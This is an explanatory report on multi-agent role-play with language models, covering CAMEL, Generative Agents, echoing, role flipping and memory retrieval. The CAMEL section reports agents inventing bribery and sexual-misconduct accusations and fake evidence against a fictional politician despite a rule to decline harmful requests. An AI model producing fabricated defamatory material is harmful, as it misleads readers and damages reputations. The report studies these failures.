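# Simulating conversations with role-playing language model agents: fluent dialogue and control over where it goes

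## What simulated conversations are, and what it means to control one

A simulated conversation is a dialogue in which language models write the participants' lines. Someone describes two or more participants, gives each description to a model, and runs a program that passes messages back and forth until the conversation ends. Such dialogues have multiplied since 2023, when *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues) set an "AI user" and an "AI assistant" to work on tasks together, and *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues) filled a small game town with 25 model-driven characters. The lines usually read well, but getting the conversation to go where its author intended is harder. That difficulty was the subject of *Play your Part* (2025), a project at JSALT, a summer research workshop on speech and language technology.

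In this report, an agent is a language model that speaks for one participant in a conversation, with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. Role-play is a conversation in which each agent is instructed to speak as an assigned participant.

### How a language model takes part in a chat

A language model continues a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) by computing which token is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. It does the same thing in a chat, which is the central point of *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models.

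Formatting makes text generation look like a chat. The software keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source: "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "system" for standing instructions at the top. These instructions are called the system prompt and might read "You are a clerk at a downtown hotel." Before every reply, the software joins the whole list into one long text, with special markers between the messages, and the model continues from the end. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and nothing else in the text indicates whose turn it is. If a programmer leaves that marker out, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

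The model keeps nothing between replies, so an agent can take into account only the parts of the conversation included in the text it receives each time. That text has a maximum length, the context window. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes what happens when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window. The application shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not be aware of it. An agent that has lost the opening turns this way can fluently contradict them.

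The application, not the model, sets the role labels, so developers can even send "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Simulation depends on this freedom, since it lets the program relaying the messages present anyone's words as anyone else's.

### Two assistants talking to each other

In an invented example, a customer agent wants a hotel room and has a private limit of $200 a night. A hotel agent sells rooms. Both run on the same chat model, and only their system prompts differ.

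The program asks the customer agent for an opening line, gets "Hello, I'm looking for a room for Thursday," and stores it in both agents' message lists. The line is an assistant message in the customer agent's list, because that agent's model produced it, and a user message in the hotel agent's list, because it came from outside. The hotel agent's answer is stored as an assistant message in its own list and a user message in the customer agent's. After ten messages, both lists contain the same words, but each labels its own agent as the assistant and the other agent as the user.

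For the hotel agent, this is close to ordinary work, because somebody asks for something and the assistant provides it. The customer agent has to act like someone who wants things, objects and holds out, but it does so in the assistant role, where the model learned to be helpful. The clerk's sales talk also reaches it labelled as user messages. In OpenAI's scheme, the assistant should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with higher-level instructions. So "Shall I book you the suite at $240?" reaches the customer agent with the formal standing of a user's request, and the system prompt has to outrank it.

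A similar failure, called echoing, has occurred in practice. An agent abandons its identity and speaks or decides as its partner would. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents, including customers with a private budget bargaining with hotels. Customer agents slipped into the other side's voice more often than sellers did, possibly, the researchers think, because training data favours company-side roles. After a hotel quoted a price for late checkout, one customer agent replied "I've saved that offer for you" and asked whether it could assist with anything else.

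An author could avoid the wiring by having one model write both sides of the conversation. But that model has the $200 limit in its context while it writes the clerk's lines, so nothing is really private. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, prefer separate agents because the author can then set each role's constraints directly. They also give a formal argument that separate agents can reproduce whatever the single model could under matching settings.

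### Why the replies come out fluent and helpful

A newly trained model has only learned to predict text, and it can continue the words of almost any character. Developers then train it on example conversations in which an assistant follows instructions well, a step called instruction tuning, and usually also on human ratings of its answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a model that plays one character by default, the helpful AI assistant.

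A system prompt can give that character a role without removing it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) searched for the assistant character in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They compared the model answering as itself, answering in one of four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story. At the middle of the three depths they examined, role-play shared 44 features with the plain assistant, while story-writing shared 7. Amplifying some of the assistant features made the characters repeatedly ask whether they could help, though they kept their identities. The main findings also held in one other small model, but how well they apply to today's largest models is uncertain.

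The effect is also visible from outside. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models playing a user who asks a multiple-choice question. The other side then claimed not to know and asked the user for the answer. A person who had just asked the question would be unlikely to answer it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stayed in the user's role in only 39% of 2,000 trials. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 80%, so the more capable assistant was worse at playing a user in this test.

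An agent's persona, the character assigned to it (background, traits, opinions and manner), does affect the words it produces. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple classifier using word and letter patterns correctly guessed which of 43 personas had produced a text 32.6% of the time, 14 times the rate of chance. But word patterns are weak evidence about decisions. A customer agent can talk like a thrifty retired teacher while agreeing to every extra the clerk proposes.

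### What people use them for

Real conversations are expensive to collect and full of private details, so developers generate training data instead. Luo and Laban build each dialogue from a sampled profile with an age, an occupation, an emotional state and a degree of politeness, and the profile then serves as a description of the speaker. If the client starts talking like the adviser halfway through, the description is false, and a model trained on that dialogue is trained on a mislabelled example. For this use, speakers have to keep their roles and personas, but where the conversation ends up often matters much less.

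A user simulator is an agent that plays a human user so that another system can be tested. It has to keep to its goal and hold back some of what it wants, because people rarely state everything they want at the outset. Naous and colleagues trained a model on the users' side of about 344,000 real chats and compared it with GPT-4o instructed to act as a user. The same assistant, working on the same maths and coding tasks, scored 74.6% with the GPT-4o user and 57.4% with the trained user model. The GPT-4o user was too cooperative, which inflated the assistant's score.

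Park and colleagues also suggest using agents to rehearse for an interview or a quarrel. The agent then has to stay difficult for as long as the exercise requires, because the user learns nothing from a furious landlord who softens at the first polite sentence. The doctor–patient simulations that JSALT chose as a test case have a similar need, since a patient who volunteers the whole medical history in one message leaves the doctor nothing to practise.

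In social simulation, researchers put many agents together to see how a group behaves. They set who the agents are and what information each one starts with, but unlike in the other uses, they must not control the outcome. If they steered the group towards agreement, that agreement would not be a finding. How much control an author needs, and over what, therefore depends on what the conversation is for.

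### Control without fluency

Before language models, developers controlled dialogue systems and game characters by writing all their behaviour by hand. In a finite-state machine, the developer lists the situations a character can be in and the rules for moving between them. For example, in "price objection" the clerk offers ten per cent off, and if the customer accepts, the program moves to "booking". A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, which the program checks in a set order to pick the next action. In 2023, Park and colleagues still called hand-authored rules the dominant approach for simple agents, and named *Mass Effect* and *The Sims* as games that used them. Early simulated users worked similarly, from a fixed goal and an agenda of pending moves. A hand-written customer cannot book at $240 by accident, because no rule leads there, but it also cannot answer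 when the clerk asks whether it needs parking unless the developer wrote a response to that question.

### The four parts of control

Language models reversed the problem, and it helps to distinguish fluency from control. Fluency is how natural and coherent the messages are, whatever the author specified. Control is how closely the conversation meets its specification. A reader can judge fluency from the transcript alone but also needs the specification to judge control.

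Suppose the author specifies that the invented hotel conversation should begin with a greeting, move to a price objection and then a counter-offer, and end with either a booking or the customer walking away. Control over this conversation has four parts, each of which can be checked.

| Part of control | What the hotel talk requires | A fluent way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The customer agent buys and the hotel agent sells, in every message | The customer agent offers to "hold the room for you" |
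| Goals | The customer agent pays no more than $200 and keeps that figure to itself | It takes a $220 room for the view, or opens with "I can go up to $200" |
| Order of events | Greeting, price objection, counter-offer, decision | The hotel agent starts with a discount, so the objection never comes |
| Ending | A booking or a walk-away, and then both agents stop | The agents thank each other for twenty more messages |

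The parts can fail separately, and the most common measure of success, task completion, can miss failures in every part but the last. In the experiments of Shekkizhar and colleagues, 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, but the rate of echoing among those deals ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting.

Staying in role is not enough either, because an agent can do so and still work against its own goal. Their hotel customer was told to find a king bed with Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. A private scoring rule gave it one point for every dollar under $150, took away one for every dollar over, and added 5 points for Wi-Fi and 3 for breakfast. In their example of an agent that keeps its role, the customer agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, hears of a suitable room at $170, objects that this strains the budget, and asks for a lower price or free breakfast. The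 hotel agent offers $175 with breakfast included, and the customer agent calls this much more reasonable and books. Under the scoring rule, the first offer was worth −20 + 5 = −15 points and the second −25 + 5 + 3 = −17. The conversation reads like a normal negotiation, but the haggling left the customer worse off than taking the first price would have.

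## Giving two agents roles, a task and rules: CAMEL

CAMEL is an easier case than the hotel because its two agents share one goal, keep no secrets from each other and have nothing to bargain over. Li and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology built it in 2023 to replace the person prompting a chatbot with a second model. On a long job, that person had to read each answer and type the next request, which is hard without knowing the field. For example, a person who has never written a trading program cannot easily guide a model through writing one.

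The researchers wrote the agents' instructions before the first message and, in the basic version, did not intervene afterwards. CAMEL is therefore a good test of how far written rules alone can keep a conversation on course.

### From an idea to a finished task

A person first supplies an idea and two roles. In the main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot, a program that buys and sells stocks on its own. The "AI user", a stock trader, gives instructions, and the "AI assistant", a Python programmer, carries them out.

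A third agent, the task specifier, then rewrites the idea. Its prompt includes the two roles, a request for a more specific task within a word limit, and the instruction "Be creative and imaginative." For the trading bot, it specified a program that trades a stock based on positive and negative comments about it on social media. The person had not mentioned social media. In another example, it turned a personalised meal plan for athletes into a 15-day plan for a female volleyball player with low iron levels.

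Li and colleagues added this step because agents usually need a concrete task and people outside a field struggle to write one. The invented detail helps produce varied training data. But a trader who wanted a bot that follows prices has already lost control of the result, and the two agents could follow every rule from then on and still build the wrong bot.

Both agents receive the specified task in their system prompts, and the exchange begins. In the notation of Li and colleagues, U is the AI user, A is the assistant, Iₜ is the instruction at step t and Sₜ is the solution to it. The history Mₜ contains all the pairs so far:

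Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), …, (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

One more step of the conversation then consists of three operations:

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

The AI user reads the history and writes the next instruction. The assistant reads the same history plus that instruction and writes a solution. The program adds the pair to the history and repeats the cycle. In the experiments, both agents used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, and only their system prompts differed.

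These equations include no step that checks messages. Every message enters the history, and both agents continue from it at every later step. If the assistant starts giving orders at step 5, both agents read those orders at step 6.

The full trading-bot conversation is an example of the role-play going well. The AI user gave 14 instructions. It first asked the assistant to install some Python libraries, import them and set up access to Twitter. It then asked for functions that rate a tweet as positive, neutral or negative, fetch share prices, and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The last instruction was for a function that runs everything once a minute. The assistant answered each instruction with code. At the end, the AI user sent the code word for a finished task, and the assistant replied that it was there for any other questions.

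Both agents kept their roles throughout, and the transcript reads like competent teamwork, but the program they wrote would crash. At the ninth instruction the assistant wrote a function named execute_trade that takes three inputs, and at the eleventh it wrote a different function with the same name that takes seven. In Python, the later definition replaces the earlier one. The final loop calls the function both ways, so if someone pasted the pieces together in order, the three-input call would stop the program with an error. The AI user's prompt allows it to declare the task done only when the assistant's responses have solved it, but neither agent could run the code, so the AI user could judge this only from the text of the conversation.

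### The prompt, rule by rule

Li and colleagues call their method inception prompting because people write prompts only at the start, and the agents then prompt each other. With the roles filled in, the assistant's system prompt begins "Never forget you are a Python Programmer and I am a Stock Trader," where "I" is the other agent. The whole prompt is written as if the other agent were speaking, which suits the chat format because each agent receives the other's lines as user messages. The AI user's prompt is much the same, with the roles reversed.

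Most of the rules that follow answer a particular failure.

The assistant's prompt includes the line "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" because the researchers had seen the assistant suddenly take control and issue instructions, which the AI user then followed. Role flipping is when an agent takes over the other participant's job in this way. The AI user's prompt has the matching line "You will always instruct me" and a rule to give instructions and not ask questions.

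Both prompts limit the AI user to one instruction at a time. Li and colleagues give no separate reason for this rule, but it pairs every instruction with a single solution. The AI user must also write each instruction either with some input (such as a file name or a figure) or with the input marked "None". They use this format because instruction tuning uses pairs in the same format, so developers can train on the conversations with little extra work.

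The assistant must begin every answer with "Solution:" and make what follows specific, with examples. This rule is meant to prevent what the researchers call flake replies, empty promises such as "I will do something". The prompt for programming tasks also requires declarative sentences in the simple present tense, which rules out "I will". It bans the assistant from asking questions as well, because the researchers had found that these contribute to role flipping.

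The assistant has to end each solution with "Next request." This prompts another instruction and keeps the conversation moving.

The AI user ends the conversation by replying with only a code word. Without an agreed ending, the agents might thank each other or say goodbye indefinitely.

The assistant must also decline any instruction that it cannot carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons or because it lacks the ability, and it must explain why. Li and colleagues intended this rule to prevent harmful, illegal and false output.

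The researchers tested whether all this wording improves the solutions. They cut the prompts down to the role assignment, "Never flip roles!", the shared task and the code word, and had GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, compare the solutions with those from the full prompts. GPT-4 preferred the solutions from the full prompts in 75% of cases and those from the short ones in 25%. In one example, a physical therapist and a filmmaker had to prepare actors for violent fight scenes. The short prompts led to a text about staying in touch and scheduling check-ins, while the full prompts led to a plan that began with a physical assessment of each actor.

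### When the program stops the talk

An agent can ignore a rule in its prompt. Li and colleagues therefore added a second set of rules, which the surrounding program enforces. It ends the conversation when any of these things happens:

- The AI user goes three rounds without giving an instruction.
- The assistant gives an instruction, which counts as a reversal of roles.
- The AI user sends the code word for a finished task.
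- Either agent fills its context window.
- The conversation reaches 40 messages.

The cap of 40 messages limits how much a conversation can cost. The model rereads the whole history before each reply, so if all messages are equally long, the cost grows with the square of their number. The model reads 0 + 1 + … + 19 = 190 earlier messages over a 20-message conversation and 780 over a 40-message one. Without a cap, two agents stuck in a loop could make thousands of calls and run up hundreds of dollars in charges.

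These rules detect some failures but don't fix them. If the assistant starts giving instructions, the conversation ends with the task unfinished. In AI Society, the team's largest set of general role-play conversations, this was the most common reason for a conversation to end, ahead of the AI user declaring the task done. In the programming conversations, the most common reason was the length limit, because code takes up a lot of text. Few conversations in either set reached 40 messages.

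The team also tried two changes to the prompts. One removed the "Solution:" and "Next request." format. The other kept the format and added a planner, an agent that splits the task into subtasks before the conversation starts. With either change, considerably more conversations ended with the code word, and fewer ended because of role flipping, where the assistant gives an instruction. But empty promises, which the format is meant to prevent, became much more common. A builder who changes a prompt to reduce one failure therefore has to measure the others again.

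### An optional critic

Li and colleagues added an optional critic, which can be another agent or a person, to make the conversation more controllable for people with strong preferences about the result. A speaker proposes several versions of its next message, and the critic picks one to go into the conversation and explains the choice. The method resembles the tree search of game-playing programs, which explore several possible moves and continue from the promising ones, but the critic chooses by a written criterion or a person's taste instead of a calculated score.

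In an example from CAMEL, an agent playing a postdoctoral researcher and another playing a PhD student write a research proposal on the ethical risks of large language models, with a professor as the critic. The critic chooses among three versions of the postdoc's opening message. It picks the one that proposes reviewing earlier research first, saying this gives the discussion a structure, and rejects another as too narrow.

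The critic is the only part of CAMEL that can judge a message before the other agent has to respond to it. However, it judges only by the criterion it is given, which in this example was to improve the performance of the task. A critic instructed to reject any message in which the assistant gives orders would guard against role flipping. It would also be a simple controller, meaning something outside the speakers that directs the conversation.

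Even the project's own developers doubt how much the critic helps. CAMEL-AI's *Critic Agents and Tree Search*, a tutorial from the open-source community that now maintains the software, reports some performance gains but adds that self-consistency remains a strong baseline for many tasks. Self-consistency means asking one model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer, with no conversation between agents.

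### Four failures that survived the rules

When Li and colleagues read through the conversations they had generated, they found four recurring problems.

**Role flipping** occurs when the two agents swap jobs. In one conversation, the AI user told the assistant to provide access to a folder of translated documents. The assistant replied in the AI user's format, with an "Instruction:" and an "Input:" asking for the first document to review. The AI user then apologised that, as an AI language model, it had no access to the documents, and offered help with grammar and punctuation.

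The trouble began with a request involving a folder that did not exist. The researchers noticed the same pattern with calendars, emails and dates. One agent asks for information the other cannot get, the other answers as an AI model without access, and both lose track of the conversation. The researchers suggest giving agents real tools for getting this information. For someone writing a simulation, a simpler fix may be to put the folder's contents in the prompt. *Under the Surface* (2024) later found that flipping rarely occurs in the first six messages and is more common in longer conversations.

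**Repeated instructions.** The AI user asked for an exercise to help actors take direction. The assistant answered "Sure, here's an exercise" and then repeated the instruction word for word. It stayed in its role and kept its polite tone but gave no exercise.

When asked to write a script that generates all possible input combinations for an application, the assistant repeated the request as a promise but wrote no script.

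**Endless thanks and goodbyes.** After one task was over, the agents kept wishing each other a great day and saying "Goodbye!" Eventually the assistant wrote "It seems like we are stuck in a loop" and, in the same message, asked whether it could help with anything else. The AI user said no and thanked it, and the goodbyes started over. Only the AI user's prompt contains the code word that ends the conversation, so the assistant could not stop the loop, though the AI user could have at any point.

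In another early trial, the conversation kept to the format and still went badly wrong. Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, used CAMEL's prompts to make an "Intelligent Agent" and a gossip columnist look for scandals about a made-up politician called John. The agents produced a bribery scheme, accusations of sexual misconduct, documents that supposedly proved the bribes, and a quotation from an unnamed political analyst. The instructions came one at a time, and every answer closed with "Next request." The rule about declining for moral or legal reasons did not stop any of it. A program can easily check the format, but in this case that check would not have shown whether the agents should have produced the content.

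### What the evaluation measured

To produce large amounts of data, Li and colleagues had a model write the roles and tasks as well. For AI Society, the model listed 50 assistant roles, from accountant to zoologist, and 50 user roles, then wrote 10 tasks for each pair, which makes 25,000 conversations. Li, CAMEL's first author, says in the talk *Building AI Society with Agents* that a second set, Code, combined 20 programming languages with 50 fields of work and 50 tasks. The team also published questions and answers in mathematics and the sciences, which GPT-4 wrote without role-play.

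To evaluate the conversations, the team drew 100 tasks at random from AI Society and 100 from Code, and compared CAMEL's solution to each with gpt-3.5-turbo's answer in a single response. For AI Society, people saw the two solutions side by side without knowing which was which, and cast 453 votes. GPT-4 also scored the solutions for both sets of tasks. The team separately compared CAMEL with gpt-3.5-turbo instructed to think step by step.

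| Tasks and judge | CAMEL's solution better | Single answer better | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society, human votes | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society, GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code, GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Single answer written step by step, GPT-4 | 68.0% | 28.0% | 4.0% |

These are large margins, but the judges compared two finished answers without reading the conversations. GPT-4 had first rewritten each transcript as one complete solution, in the present tense and as if the solution were its own. This was reasonable, since a transcript would have revealed which solution was CAMEL's. But a conversation in which the assistant took over halfway, or in which the agents said goodbye twelve times, could still win if it contained enough usable material for GPT-4 to extract.

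The write-up also gave CAMEL the help of a stronger model. GPT-4 organised and worded CAMEL's solutions, though it was told to use only what the conversation contained, while gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the competing answers unaided. In three of the four rows, GPT-4 then judged text it had written.

The published samples suggest what the voters were responding to. One task was to create a tool that analyses complex film footage, such as action scenes, and suggests the best cuts. CAMEL's solution included seemingly functional Python scripts for splitting a video into frames, joining frames into a video and tracking faces. None of them suggests a cut, and the solution ends with an instruction to develop the scripts further for that purpose. The single answer was a list of six general steps, such as identifying the key elements of the footage. I expect most people would prefer CAMEL's answer because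 it is longer and more concrete, although neither delivers the tool. The researchers acknowledge that people may favour longer answers whether or not they are better.

The results support only the claim that two gpt-3.5-turbo agents working through a task step by step produce more detailed material than gpt-3.5-turbo does in a single answer. They don't establish how well the agents kept to their roles, order of events or ending, and the counts of how conversations ended are much less favorable.

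The data did prove useful for training. The team trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on the AI Society conversations, then asked the original and trained versions 20 questions of the same kind. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers on 14 and the original's on 6. After training on all the datasets, the model solved 14.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, at the first attempt, compared with 10.5% for the original and 69.4% for gpt-3.5-turbo. Those datasets also included mathematics and science questions, so role-play can explain only part of the improvement.

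Zhuge and colleagues offer a little more evidence that the procedure can work from start to finish. Two agents wrote a simple dice game in Python that ran without human repairs. When a task specifier was added, the game became more elaborate, with two dice, a field for the player's name and a welcome image, which the researchers had to generate separately. Two of CAMEL's creators, Guohao Li and Hasan Hammoud, ran these experiments, so the evidence is not independent, and they report no failure rates. In their account of the second game, the "Python Programmer" gives the instructions and the "Game Developer" writes the code. The game still worked, which suggests that for some tasks the job titles matter less than who instructs whom.

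### What lasted

Other developers took up the design quickly. *CAMEL Role-Playing Autonomous Cooperative Agents*, a guide from LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building on language models, reproduced the trading-bot roles and the task specifier, and limited the specified task to 50 words. Li's talk describes ChatDev, a system in which agents develop software by talking to each other, as a combination of role-play, self-reflection and a chain of separate chats. The chain is an important change to the design because it lets a program, rather than the speakers, decide when to move to the next part of the work. The talk also names two open models that other groups had trained on CAMEL's data, MPT-30B-Chat and Nous-Hermes-13b.

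By August 2026, the project had grown beyond two agents in a chat. CAMEL-AI describes itself as a community of more than 100 researchers, with software that gives agents memory and tools, generates training data and simulates up to a million agents at once. Eigent AI, a startup that calls CAMEL its main project, makes a desktop program in which several agents divide computer tasks and work on them in parallel.

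The software still includes the two-agent role-play, with an optional specifier, planner and critic. *Agents Society*, part of CAMEL-AI's current documentation, repeats the 2023 rules for the assistant almost word for word, from "Never flip roles!" to "Next request." On another page, CAMEL-AI advertises the module as "zero-role-flip," promises that the user and assistant agents never switch roles, and warns people using it to watch for infinite loops.

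## Giving agents memories and plans: generative agents

CAMEL's two agents hold one conversation, and both can see all of it, while the 25 characters in *Generative Agents* talk to many partners over two simulated days and have no shared task. For Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's café, to say something sensible to a customer, the program has to retrieve what she has already heard from that customer and what she was about to do, and put both into the prompt.

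Park and colleagues call the town Smallville. Its characters run on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model CAMEL used, so anything new is in the program around the model. The researchers aimed for believability, meaning how plausible human judges find an agent's behaviour. Smallville came much closer to believability than to control.

### The memory stream

Each agent has a memory stream, a list of short English sentences stamped with the times the program stored and last retrieved them. The program creates the first memories by splitting a one-paragraph description of the character at its semicolons. The description of John Lin, a pharmacy shopkeeper, mentions his wife Mei, his son Eddy, and his opinion that his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. After that, the game adds whatever happens within the agent's sight, such as a conversation about a party or a refrigerator being empty.

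The list soon outgrows the prompt, and summarising it works badly. When the model summarised all of Isabella's experiences to answer what she was passionate about, she talked about collaborations and a clean café. With a few well-chosen memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party. The program therefore scores every memory against the current situation and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

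score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is created. In the prompt, brushing teeth is an example of a 1 and a break-up is an example of a 10. Relevance is how closely the memory matches a query describing the situation. The model turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

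The program then rescales each of the three quantities across the agent's memories, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The full formula allows a different weight for each part, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

In one of their failures, someone asked Tom Moreno, John's colleague, about Isabella's Valentine's Day party. Tom was not sure there was one, but remembered that he had to discuss the mayoral election with her there. Suppose Tom has only three memories, with the invented values below, and the query is whether there is a party.

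| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella told Tom about the party | 30 | 0.860 → 0 | 4 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.50 |
| Tom plans to discuss the election with Isabella at the party | 3 | 0.985 → 0.93 | 7 → 1 | 0.66 → 0.80 | 2.73 |
| Tom is restocking shelves | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.10 → 0 | 1.00 |

The invitation matches the question best but ranks second. In a real memory stream with hundreds of entries, a few recent conversations about the election could push it out of the prompt, and Tom would answer as he did.

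Rescaling affects recency scores more than decay does. A memory's raw recency falls only from 1 to 0.86 over thirty hours, but rescaling gives the oldest memory in the list a 0, whether it is a day or a year old. Retrieving a memory also restarts its decay, so a topic that comes up often becomes more likely to come up again.

Most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). The memory component in Mesa-LLM, a library for agent simulations, follows the same design but does not yet score relevance (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*). With Tom's numbers, leaving out relevance would rank the invitation last, behind restocking the shelves.

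### Reflections and plans

Raw observations record what other people did but not what they are like. Maria Lopez, a student, had talked with Wolfgang Schulz many times, but without reflections, she did not know what he liked when asked what to give him for his birthday. With reflections, she suggested books on music composition because he was interested in mathematical music.

A reflection is a general conclusion that the model draws from an agent's memories. The program asks for reflections when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. It shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks which three broad questions they could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then asks for five insights and the numbers of the memories that support them. The insights, including any wrong ones, go back into the memory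 stream, where later retrievals and reflections can draw on them.

Plans keep an agent's actions consistent over time. When the model had to say, moment by moment, what a student named Klaus Mueller would do, he ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, though each answer was plausible on its own. With planning, the model drafts each agent's day in five to eight parts, using a summary of the character and of the previous day, then breaks the parts into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans go into the memory stream too, and an agent can change them when something comes up.

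### From noticing someone to speaking

At every time step, the program gives the model the agent's new observations and prompts it to decide whether the agent should continue its plan or react. In an example from Park and colleagues, John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The program retrieves memories for two queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. The model condenses these memories into a summary that Eddy is John's son, is composing a piece for a class, and likes to walk when he is thinking about music. It then proposes that John ask about the composition.

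The program generates dialogue only at this point. It revises John's plan from that moment on, then prompts the model with John's description, the time, the observation, the condensed memories, his intention to ask about the music, and the question of what he would say. The model returns "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?"

Eddy treats John's opening line as another event he may react to. The program retrieves Eddy's memories of John, adds the dialogue so far, and prompts the language model for Eddy's reply. Eddy says that it is going well and that the walks help clear his head. The two continue this way until one decides to end the conversation.

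Unlike in the hotel example in the first section, the other person's lines appear as a script inside a question about a character, rather than as a user's requests to an assistant. Separate memory streams also keep private information private. Maria's crush on Klaus is in her description, and he can learn about it only if she or someone else tells him.

But the procedure doesn't specify what a conversation should achieve, how long it should last or how it should end. LangChain's *GPTeam* describes the consequences in a similar system. At first, the agents finished their current plan before responding to anyone who spoke to them. When the developers told them to give dialogue priority, they exchanged greetings and platitudes endlessly, much as CAMEL's agents kept saying goodbye. The developers finally told the agents to put a reply first if it would be rude not to. They report that this fixed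 the problem, but give no counts.

### What a user can change

The seed description is the strongest control over a character at the start. Its influence shrinks as new memories accumulate, which Park and colleagues intended so that characters would develop.

A user can also speak to an agent during the run, either as a news reporter interviewing it or as its "inner voice". The agent is more likely to treat what the inner voice says as a directive. When the inner voice told John that he was going to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

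The third way to influence the agents is to change their surroundings. If a user changes the state of Isabella's stove to "burning", she notices, turns it off and makes breakfast again. An author could use the same method to start a conversation, for instance by giving two characters a broken coffee machine to discuss, but could not control how they discuss it.

All of these change what an agent knows or notices. The model determines the wording, order and outcome of the conversation that follows.

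### The interview study

To test the design, the researchers questioned agents at the end of a two-day run. The questions covered the agents' knowledge of themselves, memories, plans, reactions to surprises and reflections. For example, the researchers asked who was running for mayor, and what the agent would do if its breakfast was burning.

Four versions of the same agent answered the questions, one with the full design and three with some or all of its memories switched off. A crowdworker wrote a fifth set of answers after watching a replay of the agent's life and reading its memory stream. Then 100 judges, who also watched a replay and could read the stream, ranked the five answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, the system Xbox Live uses to rank players, which is related to chess ratings.

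| Who answered | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. If the researchers used TrueSkill's standard settings, the ratings imply that the full design would beat the version without memory in about nine comparisons out of ten and the version without reflections in about seven.

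Park and colleagues also describe the gap between the first and last rows as eight standard deviations. This sounds larger than it is, because the standard deviation in a TrueSkill rating measures how uncertain the rating is and shrinks as more judges vote. The human comparison is weak too. The crowdworkers were not professional writers, and the researchers replaced four of their 25 sets of answers because they were incoherent or out of character.

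The more serious limit for conversation is that the study tested agents only on single questions, one agent at a time, and nobody judged a conversation. An agent can explain very well who its friends are and still go wrong after many chats in a day.

### The party

The researchers tested the town as a whole in a two-day run. They gave Isabella one extra intention, to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café from 5 to 7 p.m., and had Sam intend to run for mayor. Two days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. For each agent that said it knew, the researchers found the conversation in its memory stream where it had heard the news. Pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible.

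Isabella had invited guests and collected materials, and Maria had agreed to help her decorate. That night, Maria asked Klaus to come to the party with her, and he accepted. Five of the 12 agents who had been told about the party turned up.

No one had scripted the invitations, the decorating or the date. In a conventional game, a developer would have to write the behaviour of dozens of characters to get the same scene. Isabella might have forgotten to invite anyone, a guest might have forgotten the invitation, or nobody might have acted on it. For someone studying how news travels through a small town, the characters who stayed away are as much a result as those who came.

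The same numbers would look worse to a game designer who needs a party at five o'clock, because seven of the 12 stayed away. Three of them gave a reason, such as the painter Rajiv, who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go, so an author who tested the simulation by reading its dialogue would wrongly expect them to come. Interest expressed in a conversation is stored as a sentence in the memory stream. It affects behaviour only if the program retrieves it, or the day's summary includes it, when the model writes the plan.

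The designer could write the party into every character's plan, but that would script the event. The counts come from a single run, so we can't tell how often the party would succeed.

The word "emergent", which Park and colleagues use for these behaviours, also needs some care. Isabella's intention already included the party's place, date and hours, and the language model had been trained on many stories about Valentine's Day parties. Huxiu's *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程* (2026) reports a review of 576 social simulations in which the models could guess the purpose of the study in 65.2% of cases, and 50.6% of the prompts contained constraints. Some of the group behaviours disappeared or reversed when the researchers reran the simulations.

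### What a day of talking does to the characters

The agent Mei Lin often greets her husband formally, asks politely about his day and ends by telling him it was good talking to him "as always". Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning causes this formality.

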